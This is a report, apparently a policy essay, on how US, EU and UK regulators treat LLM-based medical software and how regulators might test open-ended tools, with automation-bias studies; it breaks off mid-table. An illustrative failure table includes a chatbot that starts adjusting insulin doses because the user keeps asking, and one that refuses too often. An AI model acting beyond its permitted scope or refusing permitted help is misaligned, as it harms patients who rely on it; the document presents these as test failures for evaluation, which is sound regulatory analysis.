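According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and had held back useful software. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the revision, said its aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". There is also a good practical argument for allowing single answers, because software that lists several antibiotics when only one suits the patient gives worse advice.

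The company first judges whether only one option is appropriate, which is a problem because an LLM can give one confidently worded answer to a question that has several reasonable ones. Without a review, nobody outside the company has to check how often this happens.

Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, think the agency has often been too conservative about low-risk software. But they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that a day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew another document, on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

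Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, and the revised text does keep the four criteria and most of the examples. The effect on LLMs could be larger, though, because doctors often ask them for one best answer. As a safeguard, the Cures Act lets the US health secretary bring exempt software back under the device rules, after a comment period, if the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

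### Where current products fall

The table applies the US rules to some common kinds of product. A maker's claims or an extra feature could change the result.

| Product | Likely US status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe that drafts a note | Not a device | It supports administration and record-keeping |
| Literature assistant for doctors, such as OpenEvidence | Exempt for many uses | Doctors can read the cited studies |
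| General-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT | Usually outside the device rules | Its maker offers it as a general assistant |
| Wellness feature on a watch or wristband | Outside the device rules | Its maker makes no claims about disease |
| Chatbot that offers patients a diagnosis | Device | The user is not a health professional |

Scribes are unregulated only while they are limited to documentation. If a company adds a feature that suggests diagnoses, that feature has to meet the four criteria or go through FDA review, even if the note-taking needs no review. Analyzing the recording for signs of illness could also make a scribe a medical device. The FDA treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a patient's cough as a device, so a scribe that did this would be one too.

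A literature assistant resembles two of the FDA's examples of exempt software, one that matches a patient's details to treatment guidelines and one that matches them to published studies. It would lose that exemption if its maker offered it for use in emergencies.

Whether a consumer chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The exemption for decision support covers only advice to professionals, and the FDA treats software as a device if it gives patients or carers recommendations about a disease. Its list of devices includes, for example, a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals, blood glucose and exercise. ChatGPT will answer much the same question, but OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose assistant.

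So a narrow calculator that testers could check thoroughly needs the regulator's approval, but a chatbot whose answers are much harder to test doesn't. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, though a rule covering every program that can discuss insulin would also cover search engines.

Some diagnostic chatbots would probably need approval, while others might not. AMIE, the Google chatbot in the Boston study, talked directly to patients with urgent appointments, so a commercial version would probably be a device. Prof. Valmed advises doctors. One of the FDA's new examples is software that gives a doctor possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. A company might be able to sell an assistant like Prof. Valmed in the United States without review if the assistant avoided urgent cases and showed the basis of its suggestions.

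The FDA also revised its rules for wellness products on January 6. It had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, arguing that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the new policy, a non-invasive sensor can estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if its maker offers it purely for wellness and the product doesn't guide medical care. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that the product can suggest seeing a professional but can't call the reading abnormal. They expect this to confuse people.

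A company could let users chat with an LLM about their readings, but it would have trouble keeping the conversation within those limits. The designers of a fixed display can check every message in advance, whereas an LLM might generate a message that the woman's readings suggest hypertension, even though its maker never intended it to give a diagnosis.

### How the rules steer developers

A company with a good LLM can start selling a scribe almost immediately. To sell a tool that spots heart attacks, it first has to run tests and apply to the FDA, with no certainty of success. The safer business decision is to build a scribe that doesn't alert doctors to heart attacks.

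Developers can also use the FDA's examples to design a product that avoids review. They can build it for doctors instead of patients, leave out images and exclude emergencies. They also have to let doctors check the advice, for example by linking to the evidence, which probably makes the product safer. But excluding emergencies rules out some of the cases in which better diagnosis could help most.

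In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the agency not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition. The Chamber represents device makers and developers of foundation models, among others, so it has an interest in keeping that definition narrow.

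This incentive fits the rapid spread of scribes and the absence of generative devices from the FDA's list. But regulation can't fully explain slow adoption in diagnosis, so some other obstacle must be holding back doctors or their employers. US companies can already sell doctors many non-urgent diagnostic tools without review, yet few doctors use AI to help with diagnosis.

### The European Union

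The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, also defines medical devices by their intended purpose. General-purpose software is not a device, even when a hospital uses it, and neither is lifestyle or wellness software. Software with a medical purpose falls into one of four classes, depending mostly on how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

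| Class | Software |
|---|---|
| I | Medical software that none of the rows below covers |
| IIa | Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or monitors processes in the body |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, or monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration |

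The maker of ordinary class I software can itself declare that the software meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The maker needs this certificate even if the doctor can check the basis of the software's advice. An assistant that suggests treatments to doctors could therefore be exempt in the United States but need outside assessment in Europe.

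Despite Europe's stricter boundary, at least one LLM-based assistant for diagnosis, Prof. Valmed, already has a CE mark. This is some evidence that regulators can approve such tools without proof that every answer is right.

The EU's AI Act also classes AI that is itself a medical device as "high-risk" if the device needs an outside assessment, as nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, activity logs, clear information for the organisation using the system, and appropriate human oversight.

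The Act requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret an output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't require anyone to explain every calculation inside a neural network. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. A company could meet much of this with good test results and honest instructions, although the instructions are harder to write for an open-ended LLM than for the eye classifier.

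The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask the organisation that used the AI what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare. If a hospital's triage software gave the woman a low priority, she might be able to ask why. A patient whose doctor used an AI diagnostic device would not get this right merely because the device is high-risk.

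European data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions. This right is less useful in medicine, where a doctor usually makes the final decision.

Most of the European Union's duties for high-risk AI aren't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products.

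A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. Some duties already apply. Since August 2026, for example, companies have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

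Products already on the market when the high-risk rules start in August 2028 can stay there without meeting them, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. This gives the maker of a diagnostic LLM a reason to launch before then. It could also discourage the maker from switching to a better foundation model, if the switch counted as a significant change.

The rules for medical AI may change again. The July amendments moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but left medical devices in it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify the Medical Device Regulation and amend the list of product laws that defines these groups.

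### The United Kingdom

The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also looks at what a product is for. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose LLM is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. An LLM that a developer adapts or markets for a medical purpose probably is one.

Scribes are more heavily regulated in England than in the United States. NHS England's 2025 guidance said that scribes that use generative AI to summarise speech, rather than only transcribe it, probably count as medical devices. Later that year, the UK government announced a review of the rules in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* and acknowledged that regulatory uncertainty was holding scribes back. It did not quantify the delay, but the admission suggests that unclear rules can slow even paperwork tools.

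The review's recommendations appeared in September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which also covers accountability, transparency and how hospitals govern AI. The commission wants the MHRA to authorise new AI models in stages, which the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars.

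Staged authorisation would suit generative models quite well. If a company can't establish an error rate for every kind of question in advance, limited early use could show which errors occur before more patients depend on the model. The first patients would bear some of the risk, so the MHRA would need to decide how much evidence to require before allowing limited use. Public support for AI in healthcare also came with conditions, including meaningful human oversight and openness about when AI is involved in someone's care.

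*UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on October 6. Acceptance alone doesn't change the law, and safety questions remain open even for scribes. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, announced in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* that it had begun investigating scribes in hospitals, where their use is growing faster than understanding of the risks to patients.

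## How could a regulator test a tool whose answers are open-ended?

The FDA is considering testing generative devices much as doctors are tested. A company would put its device through a broad exam, show that it works in something like real practice, and keep checking it for as long as people use it. The FDA set out this idea in August 2026 but has not adopted it. It also hasn't decided how many cases a company would need or what score would pass.

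A regulator can't test a medical LLM on every input, just as a medical school can't test students on every patient they will meet. Users can type anything into the LLM, its answers vary, and the supplier of its foundation model may change that model after the test. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's view that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

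In September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that was generative. That depends slightly on the definition of a generative device, because in December 2025 the FDA cleared a tool from UpDoc that uses an LLM to talk to patients but leaves the medical decisions to a fixed protocol.

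The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, is a discussion paper, not draft guidance. The FDA says the paper proposes no change of policy. The agency asked the public 26 questions and took comments until October 19.

### Sorting tools by risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other axis shows how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it.

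Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The grid applies only to products that count as medical devices, so it usually wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot. The FDA would judge these devices by what they do in practice, and an instruction would still count as an instruction even if the tool added "talk to your doctor." A conversation can start with general information and drift towards telling the user what to do, so the FDA is considering assessing whole conversations instead of single replies.

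The FDA may treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to presuming this. A tool that helps a patient prepare for an appointment is indeed much less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose today, but the grid can already separate those two by how directive they are. When two tools give the same urgent advice, the one without a clinician between it and the patient seems riskier.

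The Chamber supports the grid overall but wants objective criteria for placing a tool on it. It also warns that if requirements jump sharply from one square to the next, companies will design their products around the boundaries instead of the risks. This worry is reasonable because the existing rules on decision support already encourage companies to avoid products that analyze images or handle emergencies.

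A company can't currently tell from the grid what evidence it needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said how much testing each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device.

### The exam

The FDA calls the first stage benchmarking. The company runs the finished product, set up as customers will use it, through many test cases without involving patients. Testing the foundation model alone isn't enough, because the company's instructions, search tools and safety filters can change the answers.

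Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might want companies to test. The table gives invented examples of how a chatbot for chest pain could fail on each one.

| Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Reassures someone who is describing a heart attack |
| Staying within its scope | Starts adjusting insulin doses because the user keeps asking |
| Admitting uncertainty | Sounds sure about a guideline that is out of date |
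| Clinical knowledge | Recommends aspirin to someone allergic to it |
| Gathering information | Settles on a pulled muscle without asking about sweating |
| Calculation | Confuses milligrams with micrograms |
| Communication | Gives a warning in terms the user can't follow |
| Reliability | Changes its advice when the user rewords the question |
| Performance across groups | Misunderstands symptoms described in a regional dialect |
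| Planning and use of other software | Doesn't notice that its request for an urgent appointment failed |

A company would test only the elements that matter for its product. The last one, for example, applies to agents, which carry out several steps on their own. Refusing too often would also count as a failure, so a company couldn't pass by making its chatbot answer every question with "see a doctor".

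The company would have to fix its methods and pass marks in advance, as IDx did for its eye classifier. The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the foundation model's developer.

The FDA is also open to letting an LLM do the marking, if it is equally independent. Innolitics, which helps companies get through FDA review, has argued for this since 2024. It suggests having people mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and using those marked reports to prepare an LLM to mark the rest. At ten minutes a report, that would cut the human work from about 1,670 hours to about 170.

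An LLM used to mark a device's answers makes errors of its own, which limit what the test can prove. If the LLM agrees with clinicians on 95% of answers, it can't show by itself that the device's error rate is below 1%, because the 5% on which they disagree could include enough missed errors to put the rate above 1%. Clinicians would still need to recheck a good share of the answers the LLM passed, especially those about emergencies.

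The Chamber dislikes the FDA's term "competency" because it could suggest that a device has general medical ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent help. The FDA's ten elements are close to such a list, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. But the Chamber is right that a high total score shouldn't let a company advertise its product as a competent doctor.

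### Five ways to confirm the result

LLMs' exam scores have poorly predicted how well people do with their help, and the FDA accepts that benchmarking may not predict performance in clinics. It therefore proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five possible methods. Innolitics ranks them from lowest to highest by rigour and patient exposure to the device.

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
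| Retrospective evaluation | The company runs the device on information from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its outputs don't affect care |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients and talk to the device |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases |
| Prospective study | Investigators follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial |

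The FDA says it might not always require a prospective study. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, considers the methods reasonable and notes that companies have used them for other kinds of device. Lenz adds that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do.

The choice of test method strongly affects which problems a regulator finds. In the UK experiment by Bean and colleagues, LLMs did much worse when members of the public described the symptoms than when researchers supplied the full facts. A retrospective test using complete medical records would have missed this problem. Tests with actors playing patients would reveal some of it, but an actor with a well-prepared script may describe symptoms more fully than a frightened patient would.

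Shadow deployment is safer than a trial and uses real cases as they arrive, but it can't show how clinicians react to the advice. In the Kenyan clinics, a shadow test might have shown that the LLM's red warnings were mostly sound, but not how often clinicians would ignore them.

### Two tools on the grid

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that tells patients with chest pain whether they need emergency care. It only produces text, but that text directs someone to act, and a mistake could be fatal. On the FDA's grid, the chatbot would be in the second of the four positions for independence and near the top for harm.

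The company would have to measure both how many emergencies the chatbot misses and how many people it sends to hospital unnecessarily, because the FDA counts sending too many people as a failure too. If 1,000 people with chest pain use the chatbot and 50 of them need emergency care, sending everyone would miss nobody but cause 950 unnecessary trips. Catching 49 of the 50 and wrongly sending a fifth of the others would cause 190 unnecessary trips. Someone has to decide whether sparing 760 people a trip is worth one missed emergency.

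Measuring how often the chatbot misses emergencies in real patients would take a large study. By the rule of three, the company needs 300 emergencies with no misses to show that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of them. If only one user in 20 has an emergency, it would have to follow about 6,000 users. The company would probably start with written cases and actors, where it can include as many emergencies as it needs, and then run a smaller prospective study to see what real patients type and whether they follow the advice.

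A tool that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to correct and sign is harder to place on the grid. A draft is information for a specialist who has the image on the screen, but it also states a diagnosis, and Crowell & Moring say that the FDA treats assigning a diagnosis as an action. The tool could therefore count as giving information or as acting under supervision. The possible harm also varies, since missing a collapsed lung is much worse than missing an old, healed rib fracture.

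An AI tool that drafts radiology reports could mention any of thousands of findings. Louis Blankemeier, whose company Cognita makes such a tool, says in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) that testing every one "would be infeasible". The company could instead test the tool on the most dangerous findings one by one and check a random sample of whole reports for everything else.

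For clinical confirmation, the company could run the tool on old X-rays and then in shadow mode, comparing its hidden drafts with the reports radiologists signed. But these tests wouldn't show whether radiologists catch the tool's mistakes. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, worries that doctors will accept mediocre reports. To measure that risk, investigators would have to give radiologists drafts with known errors and count how many of the errors they corrected.

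### What would count as good enough?

Because many medical questions have no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with doctors. The benchmark could be the agreed view of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician, one who does better than half of their colleagues.

These standards can give very different results. Suppose a panel agrees on an answer for each of 100 patients, and 11 other doctors then assess the same patients. The median doctor, ranked sixth of the 11, agrees with the panel on 78 patients. A device that agrees with the panel on 80 does better than the median doctor but still differs from the panel on 20.

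The median doctor is a more realistic standard than a panel, because few doctors would match a panel every time. But the bar can be too low if the company picks the wrong doctors. A tool for rheumatic disease might compare well with general practitioners but poorly with rheumatologists. The FDA raises the question of which doctors to use but doesn't settle it. It also suggests testing the doctor and the device together if that is how people will use them, which makes sense given how little some doctors gained from a capable LLM.

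Two products with the same score can also make different mistakes. One might err on harmless details and the other on drug allergies, so a company should have to compare serious errors separately.

Showing that a device is about as good as a doctor takes many cases. Statisticians first choose a margin, the largest excess of errors they would accept. If one group of patients' cases goes to the device and another to doctors, each group needs roughly

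$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_d(1-p_d)+p_c(1-p_c)\,]}{m^2}$$

cases. Here $p_d$ and $p_c$ are the error rates of the device and the clinicians, and $m$ is the margin. The two numbers in the first bracket give a device that is truly as good as the doctors an 80% chance of passing, and one that is worse by exactly the margin a 2.5% chance.

| True error rate of both | Margin | Cases in each group |
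|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 percentage points | about 565 |
| 10% | 2 percentage points | about 3,530 |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | about 6,210 |

Testing the device and the doctors on the same cases usually reduces the sample size needed, but detecting rare, serious errors would still require a large test. The FDA acknowledges that companies may not be able to design these tests around the usual measures of effectiveness, and it asked the public how to set sample sizes.

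Companies normally base a device's pass mark on a specification of what it should do. Lenz points out that the FDA hasn't explained how to write one for a product whose outputs vary and may keep changing, and says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods. That seems right for open-ended advice, though a company could at least specify how often the X-ray tool must find a collapsed lung.

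### When the model changes

A predetermined change control plan lets a company get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. A company with an X-ray classifier might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan would describe the change, the test images and the minimum sensitivity and specificity. If the retrained classifier passed, the company could release it without another application.

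Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that companies may be unable to describe changes to generative devices fully in advance. A company can expect its supplier to release a new foundation model but doesn't know how that model will behave. Even a small change to the company's instructions to the model might affect answers on unrelated topics.

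The FDA suggests using the first exam as a baseline and repeating it after the tool changes. This is practical, but passing again doesn't prove that the new version is as safe. If both versions get 950 of 1,000 answers right, the new version's 50 errors may be different from the old ones, and may be worse. An exam too small to catch a rare error the first time will probably miss it again.

A supplier might also update its model without telling the company. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to detect this, and advises companies to negotiate contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls, from only requiring a company to keep internal records of some changes to requiring the FDA's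 permission before others.

Performance can also drift when the software stays the same, for example because a clinic starts seeing different patients. A fixed exam won't reveal this, so the FDA also suggests having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Small samples will often miss a change, though. Suppose clinicians review 200 conversations a month and the rate of serious errors doubles from 0.5% to 1%. On average, they would find one error a month before the change and two after it, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance.

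Companies often know little about the foundation model inside their own product. The FDA proposes letting the model's suppliers send it a confidential file on the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures and its safety features. A device company could then refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that this resembles the arrangement for drugs, in which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

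The file would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA recognises that suppliers have limited incentive to disclose such information, but Innolitics thinks they might do so to attract device companies as customers. A reviewer could learn a lot from the file about where a model tends to fail, but the device company would still have to test its own product.

### Less certainty before sale, more checking afterwards

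The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before it goes on sale, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this and considers it the most important idea in the paper. Its main argument is that a study before launch measures one version of a product in one group of patients, months before anyone buys it. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and a company can pay for it out of sales, while studies before launch can bankrupt a company that has no income yet.

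Innolitics has a commercial interest in easier approval, but its point about the limits of early studies is sound. The trade also moves risk from companies to patients. If a company tests 300 cases, finds no serious errors and starts selling, the true error rate could still be close to 1%. If 100,000 people then use the device before the first review, up to about 1,000 could get a seriously wrong answer. Limiting the first stage to 3,000 users would cut that maximum to about 30. The trade is much easier to defend if the FDA also limits early use, an approach the UK commission on medical AI has proposed in its staged authorisation.

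Monitoring also depends on someone noticing the errors. At the Belgian hospital that gave its staff an LLM assistant, voluntary feedback fell once using it became routine. If a chatbot wrongly dismisses a patient's chest pain and the patient ends up in a hospital, staff there may not know that a chatbot was involved. The FDA would therefore need companies to follow up on what happened to patients as well as collect complaints.

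Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. If it accepted them for generative devices, makers of other devices would probably ask for the same treatment.

The FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), in which companies can collect data from real use without first getting the marketing authorisation they would normally need. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. The pilot could show what kinds of error appear in practice and how well companies detect them. It can't show that patients do better than with ordinary care unless someone also measures how similar patients do without the device.

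### What people told the FDA

The public response was large. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Groups representing providers want the companies that make generative devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups argue the makers are best placed to evaluate the devices. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

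Much of the monitoring could fall to hospitals. The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on October 19. In earlier comments to the FDA on AI devices, reported by 24x7, it asked the agency to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. A large teaching hospital may be able to review a sample of an LLM's answers every month, but a small rural one probably can't.

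Device companies have resisted uniform monitoring rules. Their trade group, AdvaMed, told the FDA in response to an earlier request that "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" could harm both safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed prefers to build on device makers' existing quality systems. Those systems are a sensible starting point, but they usually require new checks when a company changes a device's design, and an LLM's performance can drift without a design change.

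ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, asked the FDA to compare devices with the care that patients would realistically get (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). In many rural and poor areas, that means a wait of several months or no care at all. But a company would sell the same tool in cities, where it might replace a visit to a doctor, so the FDA would have to ask who will use it.

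Some patient advocates think the paper is too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers advertise them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. A better test for medical devices wouldn't help patients who get advice from products the FDA doesn't regulate.

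### Can the FDA do this under existing law?

The FDA deliberately left open whether it already has the legal power to regulate generative devices in this way. Lenz thinks the tests before launch fit existing processes, but the monitoring ideas may need new authority. Without that authority, the FDA could let a device onto the market with less evidence and then be unable to enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it, which would leave patients at greater risk.

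The law already determines a device's class and route to market, so the Chamber argues that the FDA can use the grid to decide what evidence to ask for, but not to classify devices.

The FDA might develop its policy on generative devices through individual decisions, as it did with predetermined change control plans. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. Formal guidance could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance followed years later.

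Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are concentrating on tools outside the device rules until the FDA explains what it needs, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". Elad Walach, chief executive of Aidoc, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. Regulatory uncertainty is probably a bigger obstacle for small companies than for one like Aidoc, which has already taken several products through the FDA.

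### Report-drafting tools with a breakthrough designation

Companies that use AI to draft radiology reports are among those pressing ahead. In March 2026, the FDA gave a breakthrough designation to Cognita, a company founded by Stanford researchers and now owned by Radiology Partners, a large practice. In June, Aidoc announced that First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, had received the same designation.

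A breakthrough designation gives a company priority review, more regular contact with the FDA and, where appropriate, more flexible trial designs, but it is not an authorisation. Blankemeier told Palmer that the designation lets Cognita finish each round of development in weeks instead of months. But nearly 1,300 products have had it, and the FDA doesn't usually explain why it chose them, so the designation is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy.

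Aidoc's First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly, but its FDA breakthrough designation covers only four life-threatening findings, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Four findings are few enough to test one at a time, as companies do with ordinary classifiers, but the rest of the draft report would still need a separate test.

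Companies can't sell these tools in the United States without FDA authorisation, but some radiologists already use them in research studies that ethics boards have approved. In June, Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut planned to start trying First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units within a month. Hong has found that drafting models vary considerably but are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. Walach said a draft has to be very accurate to be useful, because a radiologist who doesn't trust it gains nothing from it.

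## Can a clinician's review or a restricted design stand in for a guarantee?

A clinician's review is a weak substitute for a guarantee, because doctors miss many of the errors in what a model writes. Restricting the model's role protects patients better. If an LLM only records a patient's readings and fixed rules calculate the dose, a company can test those rules as it would any other calculator. But this works only where a doctor can write the rules in advance, which excludes most diagnosis.

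### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, such as a suggestion that the woman with chest pain has pulled a muscle. It can also lead a doctor to overlook something because the software didn't mention it, as when an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of a note and the doctor signs it.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that measured how often doctors miss errors in AI-drafted replies. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of these errors.

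Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). For a typical draft, that is seven to nine of the 20 doctors. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with each error properly, so several must have edited a draft and still left the error in it. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor has properly checked a draft just because they edited it. Medical Economics also reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

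The simulation was small, and the doctors didn't know the invented patients. A doctor who remembers that a patient takes a blood thinner may spot a mistake that a stranger would miss. Biro and colleagues' figures also include no error rate for replies doctors write themselves, so they don't show that the AI drafts made patients worse off.

Training doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

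| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with correct ones. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, its reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with errors. Also, NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

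The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. An LLM that makes serious errors in half its cases would also be a poor product by current standards. The trial does show that these physicians often failed to catch the errors, even though they had recently learned to look for them.

Experience seems to help clinicians resist bad AI advice. In an experiment described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing rationale, but medical students deferred to the advice noticeably more. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations significantly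 lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over having no explanation. The students' confidence didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking them how sure they were would not have reliably exposed the errors.

It isn't clear why the physicians in the Columbia experiment resisted bad advice and those in Pakistan didn't, since both the cases and the doctors differed. A hospital would be unwise to assume that its own staff resemble the more resistant group, particularly if junior doctors do much of the checking.

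Reviewers can also make a good answer worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises a JAMA article that raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. Regular use of AI may erode the skills that supervision depends on. People also distrust algorithms in 75% of the studies on algorithmic advice, and experts distrust them most. The Kenyan clinicians often didn't fully follow warnings that experts judged sound. So a reviewer who rejects more advice isn't necessarily a better safeguard.

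### The cost of checking

Suppose a doctor has 100 messages to answer, and five of the AI drafts contain a serious error. Writing a reply from scratch takes her three minutes, checking a draft against the patient's record takes two, and skimming it takes half a minute. A careful check catches 90% of the errors, and a skim catches a third. The figure for skimming errors caught is close to what Biro and colleagues found, and the other numbers are invented.

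| | Doctor's time | Serious AI errors sent |
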